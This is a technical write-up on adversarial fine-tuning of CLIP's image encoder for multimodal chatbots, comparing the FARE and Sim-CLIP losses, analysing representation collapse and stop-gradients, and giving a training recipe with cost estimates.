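Schlarmann and colleagues raised this objection against TeCoA, and it applies equally to Sim-CLIP. Fine-tuning with a cosine loss could multiply each image's vector by a different positive number without changing the loss. Zero-shot classification wouldn't change either, but a language model receives the vectors without rescaling to length 1. If every vector doubled, halving the first LLaVA's matrix W would fix the problem, but no single correction works when the factor varies from image to image. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the part that connects the encoder to the language model could solve this, but FARE's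 main advantage is that it doesn't require this retraining.

A cosine loss turns vectors without directly changing their lengths, because the gradient of a cosine with respect to a vector is always at right angles to that vector. Lengths still change as a side effect, since an update that turns one image's vector also alters the weights that produce every other vector. The loss doesn't correct these changes, which could be small after a short round of fine-tuning and large after a long one.

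FARE's protection is also less direct than the objection implies, because its loss preserves the length of the class-token vector, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors of an earlier layer. The objection is mathematically correct, but experiments are needed to show whether the problem harms a particular chatbot.

### Sim-CLIP's case against squared distance

Hossain and Imteaj give two reasons for replacing FARE's ℓ2 loss. They argue that the volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so data points become sparse and an ℓ2 loss cannot easily capture the relationships between them, particularly when the data come from different modalities. They also argue that an ℓ2 loss works at the pixel level and so favours low-level features over meaning.

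The argument from dimensions can't favour cosine over distance in general, because on unit vectors the two are the same measure. For vectors u and v of length 1,

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=\|u\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos(u,v).$$

For normalised vectors, a cosine similarity of 0.9 always means a squared distance of 0.2, whatever their dimension. If sparsity makes one measure unreliable, it therefore makes the other unreliable too. Hossain and Imteaj themselves note that minimising their negative cosine is equivalent to minimising the mean squared error between normalised vectors.

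Sparsity is mainly a problem for methods that search many points for the nearest ones. FARE compares each attacked image only with its own clean original, so it does not depend on how the other images are arranged. Both vectors come from images, so the comparison does not mix modalities.

For vectors of any length, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=(\|u\|_2-\|v\|_2)^2+2\,\|u\|_2\|v\|_2\,(1-\cos(u,v)).$$

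One part of the squared distance measures the difference in length and the other measures the difference in angle. When the attacker moved the cat photograph's vector from (6, 3, 2) to (4, 5, 2), the squared distance was 8, of which only 0.09 came from length. When the vector moved to (9, 4.5, 3), the squared distance was 12.25, all of it from length. The two losses therefore differ in that FARE penalises changes in length and gives more weight to angles between long vectors. Anyone arguing for cosine would have to show that one of these differences does harm, and neither has much to do with dimensionality.

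FARE's loss subtracts one encoder output from another, so it is a mistake to say that it compares pixels. Pixels appear only in the limit on how far the attacker may change the image, and Sim-CLIP has the same limit. Matching CLIP's vectors closely preserves whatever meaning they carry.

Hossain and Imteaj also leave the frozen copy of the original CLIP out of FARE's loss. They write the loss as the squared distance between θ(x_a) and θ(x), using one encoder θ for both the attacked and the clean image, which hides the difference that may matter most.

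### What a moving target makes possible

A better argument for Sim-CLIP is that FARE's two goals conflict. FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's vector for a clean image and also to be unaffected by faint changes. The encoder can't fully do both, because the original vector depends partly on faint patterns, which is why an attacker who alters those patterns can move it so far.

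For example, the original encoder might set one entry of the feature vector to 5 when a barely visible texture is present and to 1 when it is absent. An attacker can add or remove the texture within the allowed radius, so a robust encoder has to give the same value in both cases. Under FARE's loss, the best value is 3, which leaves an error of 2 for every image. The same value gives no error under Sim-CLIP's loss, because the clean target also moves to 3. Sim-CLIP's loss therefore lets the encoder drop information that an attacker could have forged. However, it also lets the encoder drop useful information, and an encoder that drops all of it has collapsed.

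Such a conflict would explain why FARE's clean vectors shifted more after training at 4/255 than at 2/255, although the loss uses the same target in both cases.

Clean vectors could still move away from those the language model was trained on, but Hossain and Imteaj's scores suggest that they don't move far enough to matter. On unaltered COCO images, LLaVA scored 121.9 with the original CLIP, 125.6 with the Sim-CLIP encoder trained at 2/255, and 122.3 with the one trained at 4/255, with the rest of LLaVA unchanged. If the new encoders had done something like swap the vectors' entries or rescale them at random from image to image, the captions should have become much worse.

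There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. On Flickr30k, another captioning dataset, OpenFlamingo's score on unaltered images fell from 61.0 to 56.3 with the encoder trained at 2/255. Hossain and Imteaj's evaluation also seems to understate the loss from robust training in general. FARE training at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's COCO score by 2.5 points in their tests and by 13.1 points in Schlarmann and colleagues'. Still, when the same researchers tested both, Sim-CLIP scored slightly higher than FARE on clean COCO images, which would be surprising if a frozen target were essential.

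Sim-CLIP probably stays close to the original CLIP because it starts with CLIP's weights and makes only two passes over ImageNet at a low learning rate. This is a weaker safeguard than a loss term that penalizes drift, so a developer who trained for longer, or with larger updates, would have to check the clean vectors again.

### Experiments that separate distance from target

Schlarmann and colleagues kept FARE's frozen target and changed only the distance, from squared ℓ2 to ℓ1, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. Average accuracy on unaltered images outside ImageNet was 48.6% with both. Under attack at 2/255 it was 33.7% with ℓ2 and 33.9% with ℓ1, and at 4/255 it was 21.9% with both. The choice between the two distances therefore made hardly any difference. Both are sensitive to the length of the feature vectors, however, so this comparison doesn't show whether cosine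 would do as well.

The closest thing to a direct test of cosine comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, PMG-AFT, keeps TeCoA's cross-entropy and adds a term that pulls the new encoder's response to an attacked image toward the response of the frozen original. They tried several ways of measuring the gap and averaged accuracy over 16 datasets, with attacks at 1/255:

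| What the added term compares | Measure | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | ℓ2 distance | 38.3% | 22.9% |
| Image features | Cosine distance | 53.0% | 24.5% |
| Class probabilities | KL divergence | **55.7%** | **32.0%** |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the loss was applied to features and the target was kept the same, cosine loss beat ℓ2 loss by nearly 15 points on unaltered images and by 1.6 points under attack. This result supports a cosine loss better than anything in the Sim-CLIP paper does.

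This comparison has two weaknesses as a test of FARE's loss. First, the added term competes with the cross-entropy, and Wang and colleagues give it a single weight of 1 and don't mention adjusting that weight for each distance measure. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 have a cosine distance of 0.1, a plain distance of about 4.5 and a squared distance of 20. At equal weight, the ℓ2 version may have outweighed the rest of the loss. Second, the tests were all classification, where vector length has no effect, so preserving it could not help. A fair test for chatbots would put both encoders into LLaVA.

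Wang and colleagues also give the most useful evidence on the target, although ideally they would have swapped one target for another instead of adding them together. TeCoA alone scored 47.0% on clean images and 27.0% under attack. Adding the frozen target raised these to 58.3% and 28.4%. Adding a moving target as well (the current encoder's response to the clean image) changed them to 55.7% and 32.0%. The frozen target therefore mostly improved clean accuracy, while the moving one mostly improved accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Both terms used KL divergence, so the choice of divergence can't explain the difference.

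Their target is the frozen original encoder's response to the attacked image. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so any image that fools the new one also fools the original, and the term rewards the new encoder for making the same mistake. That may be why the term contributed so little robustness. FARE avoids this problem because its target is always the response to the clean image.

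Xing and colleagues use a frozen and a moving target together. They rescale all features to length 1, then add the attacked vector's distance from the original encoder's vector for the same attacked image (the frozen target) to its distance from the current encoder's clean vector (the moving target). On unit vectors these distances are a function of the cosine, so this is a form of cosine loss. Adding it to AdvFLYP raised accuracy on unaltered images from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, at 35.0%. Wang and colleagues had found no benefit from a term on features, a difference that Xing and colleagues attribute to their own noisy web images, which attacks can distort more badly. The rescaling may also have contributed, since it prevents long vectors from dominating the loss. The two targets were only added or removed together, so the result doesn't show how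 much each contributed.

Xing and colleagues retrained FARE and TeCoA on ImageNet at 1/255. On unaltered images, FARE scored 59.5% and TeCoA 51.4%, compared with 62.0% for the original CLIP. Averaged over three kinds of attack, FARE scored 22.1% and TeCoA 33.0%. FARE's frozen target may not be the reason it gained clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. Xing and colleagues made their training images with two attack steps, which are probably too few for a distance attack, and the two methods tied in Schlarmann and colleagues' ten-step runs. The two studies also used different learning rates and test sets, so the step count may not fully explain the difference in results.

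### Which combination to use

Squared distance to a frozen target, as in FARE, suits an encoder that will go into an existing chatbot without retraining. It is the only one of these combinations that penalises changes in both the direction and the length of the clean vector.

If the encoder will only classify or retrieve images by cosine, vector length doesn't matter, and cosine similarity to a frozen target is a natural choice. A version of Theorem 3.1 holds for this loss too. By the first step of that theorem's proof, no image-text cosine can change by more than √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine between the new vector and the original one. A cosine of 0.995 limits the change to 0.1, whatever the vectors' lengths. Wang and colleagues' feature comparison supports combining cosine similarity with a frozen target, subject to the reservation about weights.

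Cosine similarity to a moving target, as in Sim-CLIP, lets the encoder drop fragile features that a frozen target would make it reproduce. It is most suitable when the developer can retrain the connecting layers afterwards, because those layers can then adapt to changes in the features' direction or length. Without retraining, it relies on fine-tuning being short and changing the encoder only slightly. It also needs some protection against collapse.

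Squared distance to a target that changes as the encoder trains is the weakest choice of loss. Hossain and Imteaj print FARE's loss in this form. The encoder can reduce the loss to a quarter by halving all its vectors, which doesn't make any cosine similarity more robust and gives a language model inputs at the wrong scale.

A developer can also use both targets at once. Wang and colleagues found that the frozen target protected accuracy on ordinary images and the moving one added robustness, which is the best reason to combine them. For a chatbot, an obvious candidate would be FARE's loss plus a cosine term between the current clean and attacked vectors. The developer would choose the relative weight by testing the complete system.

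## Preventing the loss from collapsing to a constant output

Sim-CLIP's loss is lowest when an image and its attacked copy get vectors that point the same way. An encoder can reach this minimum by giving every image the same vector, an outcome called collapse.

### The constant encoder

Suppose an encoder outputs the same non-zero vector c for every image. The clean and perturbed vectors are then both c, and the negative cosine similarity is

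$$D(c,c)=-\frac{c}{\|c\|_2}\cdot\frac{c}{\|c\|_2}=-1.$$

An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image gives a clean image and its adversarial copy a cosine of 1, the highest possible value. It is perfectly robust in a narrow sense, since no pixel change of any size alters its output. But a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck then have the same cosine with any given text. On ImageNet, the encoder would choose the same class every time and be right for one image in a thousand.

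A frozen target removes this solution. Under FARE's loss, the best constant encoder outputs the average of the original CLIP's vectors for the training images, and its loss is the variance of those vectors. For example, if two photographs have the original vectors (6, 3, 2) and (2, −1, 4), the best constant output is (4, 1, 3), whose squared distance from each is 9. An encoder that gives the photographs different vectors can get below 9. A cosine loss with a frozen target also removes the constant solution, because one vector can't point the same way as two vectors that point in different directions.

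This protection fails only if the attacker can change images almost without limit. At a radius of 128/255, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, and the encoder would have to map every attacked image to the same vector. The best possible output would then be the average of the original vectors, so collapse would be the correct solution to the training problem. An attacker limited to 4/255 can't change images nearly that much.

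TeCoA's loss also prevents collapse to a constant output. A constant encoder gives every image the same class probabilities, so with K equally common classes its average cross-entropy can't fall below log K (about 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes), while an encoder whose output depends on the image can achieve a lower loss.

### Negative pairs and momentum encoders

Sim-CLIP has neither class texts nor a frozen copy, so it needs another way to prevent collapse. The problem predates adversarial fine-tuning. Researchers who train image encoders from scratch without labels often take two random variations of a picture, such as different crops, and train the encoder to give them similar vectors, a task that a constant output also solves. Chen and He (2020) review the usual remedies and propose a simpler one in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*.

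One remedy is to add negative pairs, which are pairs of different images whose vectors the loss pushes apart. A constant encoder then has a high loss because it makes mismatched pairs as similar as matched ones. CLIP's pretraining uses mismatched captions as negatives. The drawback is that the method works best with many negatives. SimCLR takes them from the current batch and, according to Chen and He, needs batches of around 4,096 images to work well. MoCo instead keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches. Hossain and Imteaj reject adversarial training methods built on SimCLR's loss because those methods use large batches, whereas Sim-CLIP uses batches of 64.

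Another remedy is a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network that supplies the targets. Gradients don't update it. Its weights ξ follow the trained weights θ as a running average:

$$\xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta.$$

Setting m to 1 freezes the copy, as in FARE, while setting it to 0 keeps the copy equal to the current encoder, as in Sim-CLIP. Values in between give a target that moves slowly. With m = 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the average after 1,000 updates and almost none of it after 10,000, so a momentum encoder wouldn't keep a long fine-tuning run close to the original CLIP.

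BYOL, the best-known method with a momentum encoder, also puts a small extra network, called a predictor, on the branch being trained. BYOL's developers first reported that accuracy fell to 0.3% without the momentum encoder, but they later reached 66.9% by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold, a change Chen and He mention in a footnote. The momentum encoder was therefore not essential, and researchers turned their attention to the predictor and the stop-gradient.

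### SimSiam's two ingredients

Chen and He's method, SimSiam, has no negative pairs and no momentum encoder. Two random variations of an image pass through the same encoder f, giving vectors z₁ and z₂. A two-layer predictor h then transforms each vector, giving p₁ = h(z₁) and p₂ = h(z₂). The loss compares each prediction with the other variation's untransformed vector:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimSiam}}=\tfrac12 D(p_1,\mathrm{sg}(z_2))+\tfrac12 D(p_2,\mathrm{sg}(z_1)).$$

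This is Sim-CLIP's formula with a predictor added. The predictor is trained along with the encoder, and the developer discards it afterwards.

Chen and He trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes without labels. They then froze it, trained a linear classifier on its outputs, and measured the classifier's accuracy. They removed or changed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts prevent collapse.

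| Version of SimSiam | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | **67.7%** |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| No predictor | 0.1% |
| Predictor left at its random starting weights | 1.5% |

When the stop-gradient was removed but the predictor was kept, the loss dropped to −1 almost at once and every image got the same output, so a predictor alone does not prevent collapse. Training also collapsed with the stop-gradient but no predictor.

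The 1.5% result is a different failure, because the loss stayed high and training never converged when the predictor kept its random weights. Chen and He therefore point out that chance-level accuracy alone does not show collapse.

Other parts of the design affected accuracy without causing collapse. Accuracy was 66.1% with batches of 64 images. Removing batch normalisation, a rescaling step, from the layers added on top of the ResNet lowered accuracy to 34.6%, but the outputs still varied from image to image. Averaging the loss over both directions did not affect whether the outputs collapsed. A one-directional loss worked with the predictor and failed without it, so the symmetry of Sim-CLIP's loss does not prevent collapse by itself.

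### Why the two branches must differ

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples*, tested where the predictor has to be placed. SimSiam scored 66.62% in their setting, while the three variants they tested all collapsed and scored 1%.

The simplest variant had no predictor and compared the two vectors directly. Another applied the predictor to both vectors, which doesn't help because the encoder and predictor then act as one larger encoder on both sides, and that larger encoder can still produce a constant output. The remaining variant, Mirror SimSiam, had the same parts as SimSiam but put the stop-gradient on the predictor's input. The encoder could then learn only through the branch without the predictor, by moving its vectors toward the predictions.

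Preventing collapse requires a difference between the two branches, but Mirror SimSiam has one and still collapses. The encoder also has to learn through the branch with the predictor, with the other branch's output as the target.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting each normalised vector Z into two parts, Z = o + r. The centre o is the average vector over all images, and the residual r is what distinguishes each image. If there are only two images, with vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the centre is (0.8, 0) and the residuals are (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6). In a collapsed encoder, the centre has length 1 and the residuals are zero.

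Under a plain cosine loss, the pull on one vector Z_a points toward its partner Z_b. Since Z_a has a fixed length, subtracting Z_a from that pull makes no difference, and what is left is

$$Z_b-Z_a=(o+r_b)-(o+r_a)=r_b-r_a.$$

The update adds the partner's residual and subtracts the image's own. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the subtraction has the stronger effect, so each update makes the vectors slightly less distinctive until only the centre remains. They tested the parts of this conjecture separately and found that training with only a centre as the target made the vectors more alike, while training with only a residual made them more distinct.

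In SimSiam, the predictor adds another term, the difference between the target Z_b and its own prediction for that image. According to Zhang and colleagues, this term pushes vectors away from the common centre and makes their entries less correlated. A predictor that only adds one learned vector to its input was enough to prevent collapse, which fits the idea that the push away from the centre is what prevents it.

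Negative pairs seem to work in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues pushed each vector away from that of one random other image, accuracy was 36.21%. Keeping only the centre part of the other image's vector raised accuracy to 47.41%, while keeping only its residual made training collapse. Moving away from the average image therefore prevented collapse, and moving away from the particular image only added noise.

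The theory is less certain than the ablations. Chen and He had suggested that the predictor instead learns to average over an image's random variations. Zhang and colleagues tested this by averaging 10 or 25 variations directly, without a predictor, and training still collapsed. Their own explanation rests partly on a conjecture. But both groups found that the Siamese network collapsed when it had two identical branches and no negative pairs, and Sim-CLIP's published design fits that description.

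### Sim-CLIP's stop-gradient only halves the gradient

In the Sim-CLIP paper, Hossain and Imteaj cite Chen and He for the stop-gradient and write that it prevents collapse. The Sim-CLIP+ paper and the Sim-CLIP project page repeat this claim. But the loss in both papers leaves out the predictor, and the stop-gradient has almost no effect without one.

To see why, consider how a change in the weights θ affects the plain loss D(R_p, R_c). The weights affect it through the perturbed vector and through the clean one, so its gradient has two parts:

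$$\nabla_\theta D(R_p,R_c)=J_p^{\top}g_p+J_c^{\top}g_c.$$

Here g_p and g_c are the gradients of D with respect to the two vectors, and J_p and J_c hold the derivatives of those vectors with respect to the weights. In Sim-CLIP's loss, the first half treats the clean vector as a constant, so it contributes ½J_pᵀg_p. The second half treats the perturbed vector as a constant and contributes ½J_cᵀg_c. Adding them gives

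$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{SimCLIP}}=\tfrac12 J_p^{\top}g_p+\tfrac12 J_c^{\top}g_c=\tfrac12\nabla_\theta D(R_p,R_c).$$

Each half of the loss omits exactly the part of the gradient that the other half keeps, so the total gradient is half that of the plain cosine loss.

Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0) and the perturbed one is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. For unit vectors, the gradient of D with respect to u, with v held constant, is −(v − (u·v)u). For the perturbed vector this gives

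$$g_p=-\big((1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)\big)=(-0.64,\ 0.48),$$

and for the clean vector it gives

$$g_c=-\big((0.6,0.8)-0.6\,(1,0)\big)=(0,\ -0.8).$$

| Loss | Gradient on the perturbed vector | Gradient on the clean vector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine loss | (−0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8) |
| Sim-CLIP, perturbed matched to clean | (−0.32, 0.24) | (0, 0) |
| Sim-CLIP, clean matched to perturbed | (0, 0) | (0, −0.4) |
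| Sim-CLIP, both halves together | (−0.32, 0.24) | (0, −0.4) |

The loss is −0.6 in both cases. Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the perturbed vector turns toward (1, 0) and the clean one toward (0.6, 0.8), just as they would without the stop-gradient.

A factor of one half should barely slow training, because Sim-CLIP uses the optimiser AdamW. With ordinary gradient descent, the factor would be the same as halving the learning rate. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so the factor almost cancels. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.8, AdamW moves the weight by about 0.8/0.8, or 1, times the learning rate. If the gradient stays at 0.4, the movement is about 0.4/0.4, which is also 1, times the learning rate. The cancellation isn't exact because the denominator includes a tiny constant. The factor doesn't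 change AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step and doesn't depend on the gradient.

Chen and He likewise write that without the predictor in their own method, using the stop-gradient is equivalent to removing the stop-gradient and halving the loss, so collapse is expected.

The Sim-CLIP+ paper describes the loss as holding one output constant and then the other, as if the two halves of the loss were separate updates. But Sim-CLIP's pseudocode adds both halves and updates the weights once. Separate updates would give nearly the same weights if the steps were small, because two small steps taken in turn are close to one step along their sum.

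So the loss as printed does not prevent collapse. The constant encoder still minimizes it, and the gradient points in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient.

### The ablations that conflict with the formula

Hossain and Imteaj's own experiments appear to contradict this. In Sim-CLIP's appendix, they trained with and without the stop-gradient, with all other settings the same. With it, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose above 60%. Without it, the loss soon reached its minimum of −1 and accuracy fell to a very low level, which together are strong evidence of collapse.

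The SLADE paper reports a similar result in its supplement, where the loss rapidly reaches −1 without the stop-gradient. The text on this ablation gives no accuracy for the run, so it is weaker evidence of collapse than the Sim-CLIP result.

If the code matched the printed Sim-CLIP formula, the runs with and without the stop-gradient should have been nearly identical. Hossain and Imteaj report the same difference for both methods, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Either the code contained something the formula leaves out, or the ablation changed more than the stop-gradient.

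Sim-CLIP's pseudocode has no predictor, the obvious candidate for the missing part. A predictor on one branch would make the stop-gradient matter in the way Chen and He found, but the pseudocode passes both images through one encoder, compares the two outputs directly and updates only that encoder. It blocks the gradient through one output in the first half of the loss and through the other in the second half, exactly as in the derivation. The actual program may differ, since pseudocode is a summary.

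A coding error could also have introduced an asymmetry. If the program blocked the gradient through the clean vector in both halves of the loss, only the perturbed vector would move toward the clean one, and the derivation would no longer apply. Chen and He found that a one-directional loss without a predictor also collapses when training starts from random weights, but a pretrained encoder might take longer to collapse.

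There is even less evidence about SLADE. The description of its ablation mentions no predictor. Hossain and Imteaj call SLADE a form of contrastive learning, which usually implies negative pairs, but they also write that it avoids the large batches such methods need. They say the loss has a minimum of −1, as a weighted average of plain cosine terms would. Adding a predictor wouldn't change this, so the minimum doesn't show whether SLADE uses one.

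It is unclear whether either method's training code contains a predictor or another difference between the branches. Hossain and Imteaj submitted SLADE's code with the paper, so a short inspection could answer the question for that method by checking whether a module is applied to only one of the two outputs and exactly where the program blocks gradients. Someone with enough computing power could also train Sim-CLIP exactly as its paper describes, with and without the stop-gradient, and compare the loss curves over the first few hundred updates.

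### Why a pretrained encoder might not collapse

The finished Sim-CLIP encoders have clearly not collapsed, since chatbots that use them write good captions, which would be impossible if every picture produced the same features. If the printed formula is complete, something about fine-tuning must have kept the encoder from producing a constant output. The explanations below are inferences from how the training works, and the papers don't test them.

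Training starts from CLIP, whose vectors already distinguish a huge range of images. It would have to erase those distinctions to reach a constant output, but it can lower the loss on attacked images just by weakening the encoder's response to faint patterns. Gradient descent tends to find solutions near its starting point, and a robust encoder is probably much nearer to CLIP than a constant one is. SimSiam's encoder, by contrast, starts from random weights, so it has no useful distinctions at the start of training.

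The gradient pulling the two vectors together also shrinks as they align. For unit vectors, its length is √(1 − cos²), which is 0.8 at a cosine of 0.6 and 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99. Once most attacked images have vectors close to their clean ones, the loss pushes the encoder only weakly toward a constant output. AdamW partly undoes this because it divides each update by the gradient's recent size, which enlarges small gradients and also cancels the factor of one half.

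The short training schedule also gives limited protection against collapse. The two passes over ImageNet come to about 40,000 updates, with a learning rate that peaks at 0.00001 and then declines. AdamW can move a weight by about the learning rate at each update, so a weight that always moved in the same direction could travel about 0.2 in total, while weights in a network of this size are typically a few hundredths. The short schedule helps only because most updates don't all point the same way. Even a short run doesn't always prevent collapse, since SimSiam collapsed almost immediately without its stop-gradient.

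These reasons apply equally to the run without the stop-gradient, which had the same starting weights, learning rate and optimiser, so if they were enough to prevent collapse in one run, they should have prevented it in both. Gentle fine-tuning can therefore explain why the finished encoders work, but not the ablation result. Until someone resolves this conflict, a developer who reimplements Sim-CLIP from the paper should assume that the loss has no protection against collapse.

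### Adding protection that works

For a CLIP encoder, the simplest protection against collapse is a frozen target, either as the whole loss or as an added term, because a copy of the original encoder is already available. The frozen copy takes up memory but needs no updates or gradients, so Hossain and Imteaj's objection that momentum encoders add overhead applies only weakly here. Under FARE's loss, the encoder being trained processes only the attacked image, while under Sim-CLIP's loss it processes both the clean and attacked images and computes gradients for both.

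Adding a predictor h would make Sim-CLIP's loss resemble SimSiam's, but the loss would then bring h(R_p) close to R_c, whereas the finished system has no predictor and needs R_p itself to be close to R_c. This gap matters less in SimSiam because its developers train a new classifier on the encoder's outputs afterwards. A chatbot's fixed connecting layers can't adapt in this way. A new predictor with random weights could also disturb the pretrained encoder early in training, when its predictions are still poor. Starting the predictor close to the identity, so that it barely changes its input, would reduce that problem. But a predictor that stayed exactly at the identity would bring back the half-gradient loss.

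Negative pairs are practical if labels are available, because class texts can serve as the negatives. The text encoder computes their vectors once, and a small batch of images can use all of them. A developer without labels could use the other images in the batch, though a batch of 64 supplies few negatives.

### Checking an encoder for collapse

The training loss can approach −1 whether training succeeds or fails. Both an encoder that has become insensitive to the attack and one that has collapsed give each image and its attacked copy nearly the same vector. The loss can also be −1 because the attack isn't changing the images, as happens when an attack on cosine similarity lacks a random start.

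Chen and He measured how much the outputs vary between images. They rescaled each vector to length 1, took the standard deviation of each entry across many images, and averaged the results. A constant encoder gives 0. If the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, each entry has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries. This is about 0.036 for the 768-entry vectors that CLIP's ViT-L/14 produces. SimSiam with its stop-gradient stayed near 1/√d.

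A healthy CLIP encoder may well score lower, because nothing in its training requires image vectors to be centred on zero. If the average of the normalised vectors is o, the variances of all the entries add up to 1 − ‖o‖², so the typical spread is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\|o\|_2^2}{d}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues also use the length of o to detect collapse, since it approaches 1 as the centre comes to dominate the embeddings. Its square equals the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two random images, which is often easier to interpret.

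| Length of the average vector | Average cosine between unrelated images | Typical spread with 768 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A spread of 0.026 could therefore be normal for one encoder and a warning sign for another. The right baseline is the original CLIP on the same images. If the spread falls sharply during fine-tuning, or unrelated images become much more similar, the encoder is losing information.

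It also helps to compare the cosine similarity of unrelated images with that of clean and attacked pairs. If images and their attacked copies average 0.98 while unrelated images average 0.50, the encoder has become stable and still separates different images. If those averages are 0.999 and 0.998, it has nearly collapsed.

Averages can miss a partial collapse. For example, an encoder could give half of all images the vector u and the other half −u. The average vector would be zero, so the average cosine between unrelated images would be zero and the typical spread would be the full 0.036. Both measures would look ideal, although the encoder could only divide images into two groups. A histogram of the cosines would show the collapse, because every value would be either 1 or −1.

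Nearest-neighbour accuracy is a more direct test of whether the vectors still carry useful information. Each test image is classified by a vote among the labelled images with the closest vectors. The two-vector encoder could get at most about 0.2% right on ImageNet. Chen and He tracked this accuracy during training, and it rose steadily in the run with the stop-gradient. Only the test uses labels, so it also works for unsupervised methods.

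Zero-shot accuracy is just as easy to measure, but it can drop for more than one reason. For example, swapping the same two entries in every image vector would lower zero-shot accuracy but not change nearest-neighbour accuracy, because the distances between images would stay the same. If both accuracies fall, the encoder has probably lost information, but if only zero-shot accuracy falls, its vectors have probably drifted away from the text encoder's.

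These checks take little enough compute to run on a few thousand clean images every few hundred updates, starting early because the reported collapses happened near the beginning of training. If the loss is near −1 and the clean vectors are as varied and informative as the original CLIP's, the encoder has not collapsed, but testing whether it is robust requires a stronger attack.

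## Running the fine-tuning and installing the encoder in a larger model

Making CLIP's image encoder robust takes much less work than training CLIP. Sim-CLIP and FARE both start from the public ViT-L/14 weights, make two passes over ImageNet, and produce weights of the same shape as the originals. The developer then loads these into a chatbot in place of the originals.

### The training run

Hossain and Imteaj train on ImageNet images without their labels, in batches of 64, using the AdamW optimiser with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Their description omits some details, so the pseudocode takes its step size and warmup length from FARE. It also assumes that the attack starts from a random point and lowers the cosine between the two copies, which is one reading of Sim-CLIP's attack formula.

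```
encoder = copy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder
ε       = 2/255 or 4/255

for each of 2 passes over ImageNet:
    for each batch x of 64 images:

        # attack: weights fixed, pixels change
        z = x + random noise between -ε and +ε
        repeat 10 times:
            g = gradient of D(encoder(z), encoder(x)) with respect to z
            z = z + (1/255) * sign(g)
            bring z back within ε of x and within valid colours

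        # training: pixels fixed, weights change once
        Rc = encoder(x)
        Rp = encoder(z)
        loss = 1/2 * D(Rp, stopgrad(Rc)) + 1/2 * D(Rc, stopgrad(Rp))
        update encoder with AdamW at the current learning rate

save encoder
```

D is the negative cosine similarity, so the attack raises it and the update lowers it. The loss as printed does not reliably prevent collapse, so a careful developer would add a frozen target or check the clean vectors during the run.

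One pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes 1,280,000 / 64 = 20,000 updates, so the whole run takes about 40,000.

The learning rate changes during training. It rises in a straight line to its peak, because AdamW's running averages are unreliable while they rest on only a few batches, and then falls along half a cosine wave. With T updates in total, W of them for warmup, and peak rate η, the rate at a later update t is

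$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-W)}{T-W}\right).$$

Schlarmann and colleagues use the first 7% of updates to warm up the learning rate. If Sim-CLIP did the same over its 40,000 updates, the learning rate would reach 10⁻⁵ at update 2,800, fall to half of that by update 21,400, and approach zero at the end.

FARE uses the same peak learning rate and number of passes as Sim-CLIP, but its batches contain 128 images, so it makes only about 20,000 updates. Since AdamW's step size hardly depends on batch size, Sim-CLIP's weights can move about twice as far from the original CLIP as FARE's. This could explain some of the difference between the published encoders.

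### Choosing the learning rate

Schlarmann and colleagues picked their settings by training the smaller ViT-B/32 with FARE at a radius of 4/255. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%, but accuracy on unaltered images from other datasets fell from 48.6% to 44.4%. They kept the lower rate because they wanted an encoder that still worked outside ImageNet.

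Changing the weight decay from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ made almost no difference because both settings barely shrink the weights. At each step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. The learning rates over Sim-CLIP's run add up to about 0.2, so a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ shrinks the weights by about 0.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.002%, in total. Even the highest learning rate and weight decay that Schlarmann and colleagues tried would shrink them by only about 0.1%. A developer who copies this recipe can ignore weight decay and focus any tuning on the learning rate.

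### What the run costs

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE needs about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. CLIP's training made 32 passes over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion images in total. FARE processes 2.56 million, or 0.02% as many. Multiplying by ten for the attack steps gives 0.2%.

A more detailed count gives nearly the same answer. If one forward pass through the encoder takes 1 unit of compute, computing gradients for the pixels alone takes about 1 more, and computing them for both the pixels and the weights takes about 2 more. An ordinary training step therefore takes about 3 units, and an attack step takes about 2.

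| Work per image | FARE | Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 20 | 20 |
| Training on the attacked image | 3 | 3 |
| Clean image | 1 (frozen copy, forward only) | 3 (forward and backward) |
| Total | 24 | 26 |

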